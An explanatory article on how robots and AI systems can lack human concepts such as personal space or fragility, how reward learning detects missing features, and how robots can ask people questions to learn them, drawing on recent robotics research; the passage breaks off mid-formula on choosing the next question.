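# Teaching an AI system a human concept it lacks, and checking that it learned it

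## What it means for an AI system to lack a concept

People judge a machine's behaviour by concepts, which are properties they can recognise but seldom spell out, such as whether an object is fragile or whether someone is standing too close. An AI system can act on a concept only if something inside it tracks that property and influences what the system does. Research on teaching concepts to machines developed mainly in robotics, where a robot has to suit the particular person it works for, and now also covers language models.

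Suppose a robot arm is handing a woman her coffee. It keeps the mug level and follows the shortest route to her hand, but that route passes ten centimetres in front of her face, and she leans back. Nothing malfunctioned, and the robot did well on every quantity it computed, but it did not compute how close the mug came to her face.

### State, feature, representation, reward

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied a mug handover much like this one, with a state of 19 numbers that give the positions and rotations of the gripper, the table, the laptop and the person. A *feature* is a function that turns a state into one number for how strongly some property is present, such as the tilt of the mug. The features together make up the system's *representation*. A *reward function* scores states, and the robot plans the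 path with the highest total score. In its simplest form the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the feature values in state s, and the weights θ express how much each feature matters and whether more of it is better or worse. Hwang and colleagues simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, one of which was the mug's distance from the person's face. Even with only five features, this gives 242 different preferences.

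Suppose the coffee robot has two features, path length and tilt, each with weight −1. A level path past the woman's face has length 1.0 and scores −1.0. A level detour has length 1.3 and scores −1.3, so the robot takes the path past her face. Add a third feature, closeness to the face, with weight −2. If closeness is 0.8 on the short path and 0 on the detour, the scores become −2.6 and −1.3, and the robot takes the detour. Reweighting the original two features could not have made the robot prefer the detour *because* it avoids her face, since two states with the same feature values have the same reward whatever the weights.

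Nobody writes the list of features for a neural network. Training produces thousands of internal numbers. Here, the network has a feature for a property if some simple function of those numbers varies with that property.

### Three ways to lack a concept

**The inputs lack the information.** A camera cannot show how far an object will give before it breaks. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed people wearing a pressure-sensing glove as they handled objects. They then asked four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to compare pairs of clips on properties such as which bottle was fuller or which pillow was softer. The models averaged 66.4% correct when the property was visible in the video, but 49.8% when an opaque wall or the person's hand hid it, where chance was 50%. The gap persisted among tasks that had both a visible and a hidden version, so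 harder questions do not explain it. Adding the glove's readings to the prompt as text raised accuracy on the hidden properties to 62.9% without any training.

The system needs a new input, which explanation can't replace. The input doesn't have to come from a physical sensor. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. A learner whose inputs included objects' positions but not their attributes inevitably learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The right input is also not sufficient by itself. *MIM-VLA* (2026) describes a robot policy, the part that chooses movements, with feedback from the gripper's motor as an added input. When it gripped soft objects absent from training, squeezing reduced their visible area by 12.5% on average, compared with 28.0% for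 a baseline policy. But the robot succeeded with an unfamiliar raw egg in only 6 of 20 trials.

**The inputs hold the information, but no feature computes it.** The coffee robot is an example. Its state includes the positions of the gripper and the person, but nothing in the robot uses them to calculate how close the two are. Large learned models can have the same gap. In *SWEEP-Bench*, Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) trained eight robot models to handle objects on a conveyor belt at 13 speeds. A few past camera frames are enough to work out the speed, since a small network that compared two frames a tenth of a second apart estimated it with an average error of 0.010 metres per second. Yet adding past frames raised the success rate by at most one percentage point in five of the eight models. The researchers also fitted linear probes, simple functions that try to read a quantity from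 a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the speed well in the three models that did benefit (R² of 0.86 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect) and less well in the other five (R² of at most 0.58), so having a feature is a matter of degree.

The remedy here is to build the feature, by writing it or teaching it, and the benefit can be large. One of the five models scored 31 on a real conveyor without the belt speed as an input and 80 with it.

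**The system has a feature for the concept, but the person's word is not linked to it or the system does not use it.** A robot may have an internal number for closeness to people and still ignore "give me some room". *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that one policy made nearly the same movement when random letters replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) offers the explanation that training a pretrained model only to predict actions gradually distorts its original link between words and images.

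The break can also lie between the feature and the output. In the fragility example, the robot's vision component would distinguish glass from plastic, but its gripper would close equally hard on both. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one vision-language model's answer hardly responded to a change in the image. In each of six models, a probe on the vision component distinguished changed images from unchanged ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, while the model's answer changed in fewer than one case in seven. Because these cases were picked for insensitivity, they show that the disconnection occurs but provide little evidence of how often. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked more broadly, at three models and twelve benchmarks. They could read the evidence for the right answer from the middle layers, but it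 had little effect on the output until the last few layers.

More examples of fragile things would not help that robot much. It needs a connection: a weight in the reward, a link from the word to the feature, or training in which success depends on using the feature. All three gaps can look alike from the outside, because the robot moves the mug past the face in every case. A teacher who guesses the wrong cause will spend effort on the wrong remedy.

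### Why demonstrations convey a concept poorly

The natural way to teach personal space is to guide the arm through the handover correctly a few times. Each example of the whole task is a *demonstration*, and inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. It assumes that people tend to show paths that score well by their own standards, choosing a path τ with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(τ)), and it searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrated paths likely.

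Many different rewards can fit the same demonstration. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who steers a cup around a laptop. She may want to keep liquid off the laptop, but she could also care about keeping the cup upright, or just like curved paths. These rewards all fit the demonstration, but they differ once the laptop moves. The more numbers there are in the state, the more rewards fit. Diverse demonstrations would rule out the wrong ones, but people have to supply each demonstration.

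The ambiguity remains even when the robot already has the right features. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature an attention level βᵢ, which represents how consistently the person paid attention to it while demonstrating. The probability of a path is then proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where βᵢ and θᵢ appear only as a product. If the demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, that product is near zero, and the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ ≈ 0) or does care but was busy keeping the cup level (βᵢ ≈ 0).

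Corrections, in which the person pushes the arm during the task, have the same problem. A push away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table edge and lengthens its path. Ngui and colleagues placed a harmless cup beside the laptop and gave four learning models examples of the arm moving away. All four marked the area around both objects as bad, instead of only the area around the laptop. When the person moved the laptop instead and the robot's motion stayed fixed, one of the four learned roughly the right feature. The researchers generated these examples themselves, so the experiment tested what the data can convey but not how well ordinary users would supply it.

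Bobu and Peng write in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that demonstrations teach how to do a task, not what matters in it. They become far more useful once the robot has the relevant feature. If it already has "distance from the laptop", it can often learn how much weight to give that feature from a single demonstration. This is the reason to teach features separately, for instance through feature traces, in which a person guides the robot's arm from where a property is strong to where it is weak.

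### Representation alignment

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, turned this into a general problem. A person and a robot face the same sequence of states s but observe it differently, the person through eyes and ears (o_H) and the robot through its sensors (o_R). Each condenses the observations into a representation, φ_H for the person and φ_R for the robot. The problem is to find the φ_R that maximises an alignment score ψ:

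ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

The matrix F translates the robot's features into the person's using only rescaling and addition. The sum measures the error of the best such translation over all state sequences. The last term is a penalty of λ for each dimension of the robot's representation.

The score reflects four goals. A representation should capture everything relevant to the task, which keeps the sum small. It should leave out what is irrelevant, so the score penalizes dimensions. The person's representation should be recoverable with little human time and effort, so F has to be simple, because a complicated translation would take a great many labelled examples to learn. Finally, people should be able to understand the representation. This takes almost no extra work, since a robot with a good translation can show people examples labelled with its own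 estimates.

Raw camera images do badly in this respect. They may contain all the information about personal space, but rescaling and adding pixel values can't extract it, and the images have an enormous number of dimensions. A short list of hand-written features is easy to use and read, but it fails outright if closeness is not on it. In one comparison, features taught one at a time gave about a third of the alignment error of the raw input, but this advantage disappeared when the features were taught noisily.

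The formula is more useful as a standard for comparison than as a procedure, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve it. Nobody can observe φ_H directly. The score also misses two problems that matter to a teacher. It measures whether the concept can be recovered from the representation, so a robot that represents closeness perfectly but gives it zero weight still gets a perfect score. And because the score adds up errors over all states, a feature that is wrong only in a few rare, dangerous states lowers it very little.

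### Proxies, and two tests of success

A feature of that sort is often a *proxy*, meaning a different property that matches the intended concept on the teaching examples but differs from it elsewhere. For example, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) defined personal space for a robot arm as keeping away from the person, with more room in front of them than at their side. If the robot approaches from the front in every teaching example, distance alone fits the examples just as well. A robot that learns distance alone will then stay needlessly far away at the side or, with a smaller radius, come too close in front.

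A model can raise its test score by using proxies. After Zeng and colleagues trained a model on video alone, its accuracy on the properties hidden from the camera rose to 67.4%. They suspect that it learned to use visual correlates, such as the thickness of a bundle of stretched rubber bands as a proxy for the number of bands.

A teacher therefore needs to test both whether the system agrees on new cases, especially those where the concept and a likely proxy give different answers, and whether it gets its answers for the right reason. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, ran both tests on personal space. They asked three small models to sort images from a robot's camera into four danger levels, based on the distance zones of the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, and to draw a box around the person concerned. Overall, the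 models classified the images no better than a random baseline. Their boxes overlapped the right person no more when the danger level was correct (0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was wrong (0.215). This is unsurprising, because with accuracy that low, many of the correct answers were probably luck. The design is still worth copying, because a danger label alone can't show whether a model found the person.

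### Do large pretrained models already have the concepts?

A serious objection to all of this is that any current language model can explain personal space, and most everyday concepts are well represented in text and images. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) use "automatic convergence" to name the general view that the gap between human and machine concepts shrinks as models grow, until it vanishes. There is evidence for this view. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is already overwhelming evidence that different models converge on similar representations, and even resemble the human brain.

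Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap. They may be right, but their point mostly concerns concepts that machines have and people lack, and it gives little reason to expect machines to keep lacking ordinary human concepts. Two other replies are stronger.

Some concepts are personal, local or counterintuitive. For example, one woman wants nothing to pass on her left, where she cannot see well, and one family treats a steel tin as fragile because of what is inside. A general model can interpret these preferences once someone states them, but it cannot infer them beforehand. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which uses a language model to edit a robot's features, reports that the model's common sense handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones.

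The other reply is that holding a concept is different from using it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters converge in how they process their inputs but much less in the computations that lead to a decision. Some of the similarity does not come from learning, since untrained models scored higher on the similarity measure (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The difference between holding and using a concept has practical consequences for robots. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose robot policies instructions such as "pick up the hot pan", where the sensible grip is the handle. The policies chose the correct part of the object only about half the time, and more specific wording barely helped.

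For widely shared concepts, then, the objection is largely right about large language and vision models. The teacher has less need to build a feature for fragility from nothing and more need to connect the existing one to the gripper. But when a robot arm has only a short list of hand-written features, or a wish is particular to one household, the concept is absent and someone has to teach it.

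## Detecting that a concept is missing

Someone has to notice that a concept is missing before anyone can teach it. People seldom know what a robot computes, so it helps if the robot can detect the gap itself from what people do. If a woman keeps pushing a robot's arm in ways that no weighting of the robot's features can explain, she probably cares about something those features leave out.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't detect that a concept is missing. It compares reward functions with one another and favours whichever fits best, even if they all fit badly. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example involving personal space. A woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, which happens to bring it nearer the table. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, so it learns to move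 closer to the table.

### Confidence from a single push

To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well its features explain a push. They multiply the score in the exponential model of how people choose paths by a number β, giving exp(β θ·φ(τ)). β describes how reliably the person picks high-scoring paths. At β = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β the person nearly always picks the best path. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it, because a person's choices will look erratic if they pursue a goal the robot cannot represent. A low β therefore means low confidence in the features.

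The estimate takes four steps:

1. The robot measures the push a and its effort ‖a‖², the sum of the squared torques on its joints.
2. It works out how the push would bend the rest of its path, and what values its known features would take along the bent path.
3. It searches for a*, the weakest push that would have given those features the same values.
4. It compares the two efforts. With k as the number of dimensions of the push, β = k / (2(‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)), so β is proportional to 1/(‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²).

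The weights θ do not appear in the result because all pushes that give the features the same values have the same reward, whatever the weights, so only effort distinguishes them. The estimate is therefore quick enough to use while the arm is moving.

Suppose height above the table is the robot's only feature and k/2 = 1. The woman pushes almost straight down with an effort of 4, when the least effort that would have changed the height as much is 3.8. Then β = 1/(4 − 3.8) = 5, so she very likely meant to change the height. Later she pushes the arm sideways, away from her face, again with an effort of 4. The arm drops slightly, but a downward push with an effort of 1 would have lowered it just as much. If she had only wanted to change the height, she would have wasted most of her effort, so β is now only 1/(4 − 1) ≈ 0.33.

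In Bobu and colleagues' 2022 work on feature traces, the robot asks for a new feature whenever β falls below a threshold ε. With ε = 1, the robot would adjust its weight on height after the downward push and ask for a new feature after the sideways one. The new feature starts with a weight of zero, and the robot then uses the push that triggered the request to set the weight.

The 2018 method made the robot learn less from pushes that the features in its model could not explain, but the robot did not ask for anything. To calibrate the method, the researchers had 12 people push a seven-joint arm to change a cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They then computed β as if the robot's model included only some of these features. On average, β was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting, and close to zero otherwise. The researchers used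 these data to estimate the probability that a push with a given β concerned a feature in the model, and they scaled the robot's learning by that probability.

In a test with 12 participants, this cautious robot ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push, but only when the correction involved a feature the robot didn't know. When it already knew the feature, the two did equally well. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the cautious robot, but did not rate it as better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push about personal space avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

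### Confidence from demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to complete demonstrations. The weights no longer cancel out, so the robot has to estimate β and θ together. It starts with 19 weightings of three features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and treats every combination as equally probable. After each demonstration, it raises the probability of the combinations that make the demonstrated path likely compared with 1,500 alternative paths. All weightings have length 1, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would give identical predictions, and the size of β would mean nothing. The robot reports a gap if the most probable β lies below ε for every weighting.

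Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot had features for speed, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred a high β and the correct weighting of its features from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for that distance, and its probabilities spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

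The same test should work for fragility, which Bobu and colleagues give as an example. If someone guides the arm in a wide curve around a wine glass but straight past a steel bowl, no weighting of speed, height and distance from the laptop will explain the difference.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A low β shows only that a person's behaviour does not fit the model. The cause could be a missing feature, but the person could also be clumsy or distracted, or choose paths in a way the exponential formula does not describe. According to the 2020 paper, its method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person.

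The two remaining laptop demonstrations were clumsy because they came too close to the laptop. Judging by either one alone, the robot might have asked for a feature it already had. Careful people can also look clumsy if the robot's feature differs from their own idea of the concept. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually. But the robot's feature added up the height over the whole path, so the best path by that measure lowered the cup to the table immediately. After one typical demonstration, no weighting clearly stood out, but after all 12 the robot found the right one. Waiting for several demonstrations is therefore a simple way to guard against false alarms.

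Misses are harder to prevent. In another trial, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but sat in a different place, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop, because distance from the laptop was serving as a proxy for personal space. Other participants went straight past the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, confidence stayed low, although the laptop weighting remained slightly more likely than the others. The variety of paths helped, since more paths like the misleading ones would only have strengthened the error.

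Misses also become more common as the reward function becomes more flexible, because a neural network that takes in the whole state can fit a reward that explains almost any single demonstration. The test works best for robots with a short list of features, which are also the ones most likely to lack a feature they need.

Another weakness of the formula for pushes is that it depends on how hard people push. If the features change in proportion to the push, ‖a‖² − ‖a*‖² is the squared size of the part of the push that affects no known feature. Suppose the woman repeats her sideways push at half the strength. The efforts fall from 4 and 1 to 1 and 0.25, β rises to 1.33, and a robot with ε = 1 does not ask for a new feature. If she repeats her downward push three times as hard, the efforts become 36 and 34.2, β falls to 0.56, and the robot asks for a feature it already has. No value of ε gives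 the right result in both cases. The ratio of the two efforts would distinguish the two pushes, because it stays at 0.25 for the sideways push and 0.95 for the downward one at any strength.

With a higher ε, the robot detects more missing features and learns fewer wrong lessons from pushes it has misread, but it interrupts people more often about features it already has. A threshold can't be copied from one robot to another, since β has no natural scale. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating ε on a few simulated demonstrations, where the designer knows whether a feature is missing.

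The right setting depends on how much harm each error does. An unnecessary question about a mug of hot coffee does much less harm than a burn, which is a reason to set ε high. What the robot does after an alarm also matters. The 2020 paper proposes that a robot sharing a task with someone should stop and ask, while a robot doing its own task close to someone may ignore the push and carry on. The second policy works poorly for personal space, because the arm would continue past the woman's face after she had tried to move it.

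### What an unseen feature can cost

A missed feature does more harm the more the person's reward depends on it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this with a quantity they call *teaching risk*. The person's reward is θ·φ(s), with θ scaled to length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or blend them together. Any change v in the features with Av = 0 is invisible to the learner. The teaching risk is the largest difference in reward that an invisible change of length 1 or less can make:

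ρ(A; θ) = max { θ·v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

Let μ_T and μ_L be the average feature totals that the teacher and the learner collect, with later steps counting for less. If the learner copies the teacher perfectly as far as it can see, it loses at most ρ·‖μ_T − μ_L‖ in reward. If it copies only approximately, the bound has an additional term for the visible error.

Suppose a woman using a coffee robot cares about how level the mug is, with a weight of 0.6, and how far it stays from her face, with a weight of 0.8. The robot sees only levelness, so A = (1 0). The invisible changes are those in distance alone, and the risk is ρ = 0.8. If the robot keeps the mug exactly as level as she does but its total for distance is 0.5 lower, it loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A robot that saw only distance would have a risk of 0.6, so if she can teach only one of the two features, distance is the better choice. If a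 robot instead sees only the sum of the two features, then A = (1 1), and the invisible changes raise one feature and lower the other equally. These changes matter little to her, so the risk is only (0.8 − 0.6)/√2 ≈ 0.14.

A perfect demonstration can mislead a learner that lacks a feature. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five squares, with rewards that rise from left to right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle square. The best behaviour is to go to the right end and stay around there, but to the learner this looks the same as going to the left end, the worst behaviour. The teacher can limit the damage by instead stepping back and forth between the middle square and the one to its right. The learner's worst misreading is then to step between the middle square and the one to its left.

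Their theory also helps explain when β will be low. Under a technical smoothness condition, they prove that if ρ is above zero, the teacher's best behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the robot can express, which the robot detects as a low β. They also prove that if ρ is small, the behaviour looks nearly optimal under at least one such reward, so a robot will tend to overlook features that matter little. The theory does not guarantee that the robot will notice features that matter a lot, and the people who avoided the laptop by accident show that it may not.

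Teaching risk is a tool for the teacher, because the formula requires the true weights, which the robot does not know. A teacher who knows roughly what she cares about can use it to decide what to teach first. Haug and colleagues propose teaching the feature that lowers ρ the most at each step.

### A known feature that the demonstrations never settled

Confidence estimation does not help when the robot has the right feature but the demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, leaving the feature's weight ambiguous. A reward that counts only the tilt of the mug explains such demonstrations well, so β stays high and the robot reports no gap. In this case the robot only needs to find out the weight, whereas a missing feature would have to be taught.

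Merker and colleagues designed *ambiguity-sensitive querying* (ASQ), published in May 2026, for this second problem. It uses how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People's distance from the laptop varies little if they consistently attend to it and widely if they don't.

The normal amount of scatter differs between features, so the robot needs a baseline for each one. For every possible subset of features, the researchers simulate a person who attends only to that subset. They repeatedly draw 10 demonstrations from each simulated person and record the variance of each feature. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for when people attend to it and one for when they do not. If the observed variance of laptop distance is, say, 30 times as likely under the second distribution as under the first, the odds are 30 to 1 that people neglected the laptop, assuming both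 possibilities were equally likely beforehand. The robot multiplies these likelihoods across all features and picks the most probable set of neglected features.

The prior knowledge comes from a language model, which is used to assess whether each feature matters for the task. Without this filter, the robot would ask about everything people rightly ignore, such as the distance to an apple on the table. But the model is prompted to identify what a typical person would consider necessary and to exclude a feature when in doubt. This step could easily filter out a preference particular to one household, such as keeping the arm away from one woman's left side. ASQ also needs the feature to be on the list already, since it cannot compute the variance of an unlisted feature. Other systems use a language model to suggest features missing from the list.

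The robot then names the neglected feature, for example with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. It uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about that feature and the original ones mainly to learn about the other features.

In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward faster than requests about random features did, and it came close to a version that was given the correct answer. With two neglected features, the advantage depended on which two they were. When the neglected feature was height above the table, there was little to gain because the original demonstrations happened to keep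 the cup low. The simulated teacher followed the same formula the robot assumed, so these results are a best case.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment. In another, it first showed the path it would take, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers scored the paths the robot preferred after learning, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its path and by 0.018 when it asked without comment.

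This gain of about 2% of the range depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did change what people did. Nearly all of them reported concentrating on it, while those who watched the robot's path often misjudged what it had failed to learn. The question may help mainly by giving the robot a good reason to interpret the new demonstrations as being about that feature. It did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve liked this condition best, as many as preferred to see the robot's path.

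### Asking for choices instead of demonstrations

Someone who struggled to show a feature the first time may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), from the same group, therefore replaces the extra demonstrations with *preference queries*, in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks the better one. The method starts with the ASQ diagnosis, which sorts features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it has learned about the weights of the well-taught features, discards what it had inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Most of that uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the two paths tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate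 on.

In simulation, correcting the starting point this way gave scores 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than the standard method, which takes the demonstrations at face value. These are averages over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8% after four questions, came in a case about personal space, where the arm was carrying a kitchen utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

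A study with 12 people tested corrected and uncorrected starting points, each with and without explanations. After ten questions per task, correcting the starting point and adding explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for the people who had given demonstrations in the May study. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant.

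In both user studies the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, so neither study shows how often demonstrations from real, inattentive people would lead to a wrong one. In the October simulations, a robot that mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one discarded a correct weight and performed worse until the answers restored it. Explanations can also hurt performance. With a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. People who attend only to the distance from someone's face reveal nothing about how to balance it against keeping the mug level, and the weight on that one feature grew too large relative to the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected feature, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

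## Asking the person which features matter

A robot can also ask people directly which features matter to them. Answering takes a few seconds and little effort, and the answer is about the feature itself, whereas a demonstration or a push reflects several at once. But people can only answer about features the robot can name or show.

### Three kinds of question

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question a robot can ask while learning a skill. In a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right ("Can I pour cereal like this?"). In a *demonstration query*, it moves to a starting position and asks the person to show the task from there. In a *feature query*, it asks about one aspect of the task in general ("Should I keep this orientation at the start?"). For the coffee robot, "Was that handover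 all right?" is a label query, and "Does it matter how close the mug comes to your face?" is a feature query. If the woman answers no to the label query, the robot still doesn't know whether the speed, the tilt or the closeness bothered her.

To see which questions people ask, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 participants two video demonstrations of each of four simple tasks with coloured blocks and bins. Participants could question the experimenter before and while trying each task themselves. They each asked roughly 41 questions, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Of the feature queries, 28% were about whether a feature mattered at all, 35% about whether it had to have a certain value, 27% about whether it could have a certain value, and 10% about which values it could have. The set-up probably inflated the share of feature queries, because participants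 could replay the videos and had little reason to request another demonstration.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill, using a different type of query for each. Thirteen people judged the feature queries the smartest. Ten found the label queries easiest to answer, but the difference in ease was not significant. The average times in seconds were:

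| Query | Robot asks | Person answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |

Some people misunderstood a feature query and needed the experimenter to repeat it. With these people excluded, feature queries took 4.1 seconds to answer. The robot did not learn from the answers, so the experiment shows how long each type of question takes to answer but not how much a robot would learn from it.

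Two of the study's recommendations apply to personal space. In the first experiment, 59% of feature queries came with a gesture or a movement, as when someone tried several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot could hold the mug at several distances from the woman's face while asking whether the distance matters, so it would not have to describe the feature in technical terms. It should also accept answers such as "sometimes". When the study's robot asked whether it could pour from different heights, one participant could not answer yes or no because it depended.

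### The origin in text classification

Feature queries came to robotics from text classification, where the features are words and short phrases. People usually teach a classifier by labelling whole documents. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (2006), Raghavan, Madani and Jones also had people mark the words that would help to recognise a topic. People took 2.8 seconds on average to mark a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document.

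The researchers compared the words people marked as relevant to each topic with the 20 most informative words, calculated from the full labelled collection. Of the words people marked, 58% were among those 20, and people found 65% of the 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 35% and 38%. One participant with no background in finance often confused articles about earnings with articles about acquisitions, yet she missed only six of the 20 useful words for earnings. People may therefore know which features matter even when they can't judge individual cases reliably. However, one participant didn't mark "ct" as relevant to earnings because she realised that it stood for cents only after reading the documents.

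The classifier multiplied the counts of marked words by 10 and left the other counts unchanged, so that a word people had overlooked could still contribute. The researchers simulated teaching with the marks they had collected. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. After seven labelled documents, marking words raised the score from 0.04 to 0.60 for articles about Hurricane Mitch and from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball from hockey. For Hurricane Mitch, asking about words for more than ten rounds added little.

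### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, adapted the idea to learning reward functions. Their robot shows a person two paths and asks which one they prefer, then which feature was most responsible for that preference. The researchers call this combination of questions a *rich query*.

The robot treats both answers as evidence about the weights θ. Let Φ(A) and Φ(B) be the feature totals along the two paths. The model for the choice is the same exponential one as for demonstrations, applied to two paths:

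P(A | θ) = exp(β_c θ·Φ(A)) / [exp(β_c θ·Φ(A)) + exp(β_c θ·Φ(B))]

The model for the reason assumes that people tend to name the feature f with the largest product of its weight and the difference between the paths:

P(f | θ) = exp(β_f θ_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β_f θᵢ |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

The numbers β_c and β_f express how reliable each kind of answer is. The robot starts with a belief b(θ), which gives each candidate weighting a probability, and updates it after the person gives a choice c and a reason f:

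b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(c | θ) · P(f | θ)

Multiplying the two probabilities treats the answers as independent given θ, so a person who picks the wrong path can still give useful information about the feature.

The second formula works correctly only if every feature is defined so that more of it is better. If the robot represents *closeness* to the face with a weight of −0.8, the formula makes closeness the least likely reason, even when closeness decided the choice. Using *distance* from the face with a weight of 0.8 avoids the problem, as does replacing θ_f with its absolute value.

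Suppose the coffee robot has two features, distance from the woman's face and how level the mug stays. It assigns equal probability to the weightings (0.8, 0.2), which gives more weight to distance, and (0.2, 0.8), which gives more weight to levelness. Path A scores 1 higher than path B on both features, and both β values are 2.5.

1. The woman chooses A. Under either weighting, A's reward is higher by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the probability of this choice is 1/(1 + e^−2.5) ≈ 0.92 in both cases. The belief in the first weighting stays at 0.5.
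2. She names distance as the reason. Under the first weighting, the probability of this answer is e²/(e² + e^0.5) ≈ 0.82, and under the second it is 0.18. The belief in the first weighting rises to 0.5 × 0.82 / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18) ≈ 0.82.

The same two answers about another such pair would raise the belief to 0.95. A different pair could have made the second question less necessary. If A were ahead by 1 on distance but behind by 1 on levelness, choosing A would alone move the belief to 0.82. Feature answers are most useful when the robot can't find a pair that isolates the trade-off, and finding one gets harder as the number of features grows.

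### Choosing the next question

Basu and colleagues pick the pair of paths with the highest *expected volume removed*. An answer counts against a weighting to the extent that the weighting made the answer unlikely. The volume that answer a removes is therefore the average of 1 − P(a | θ) over the current belief. Since the robot does not know the answer in advance, it averages over all possible answers. If p(a) is the probability it currently gives to answer a, the score of a question is

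Σₐ p(a)(1 − p(a))

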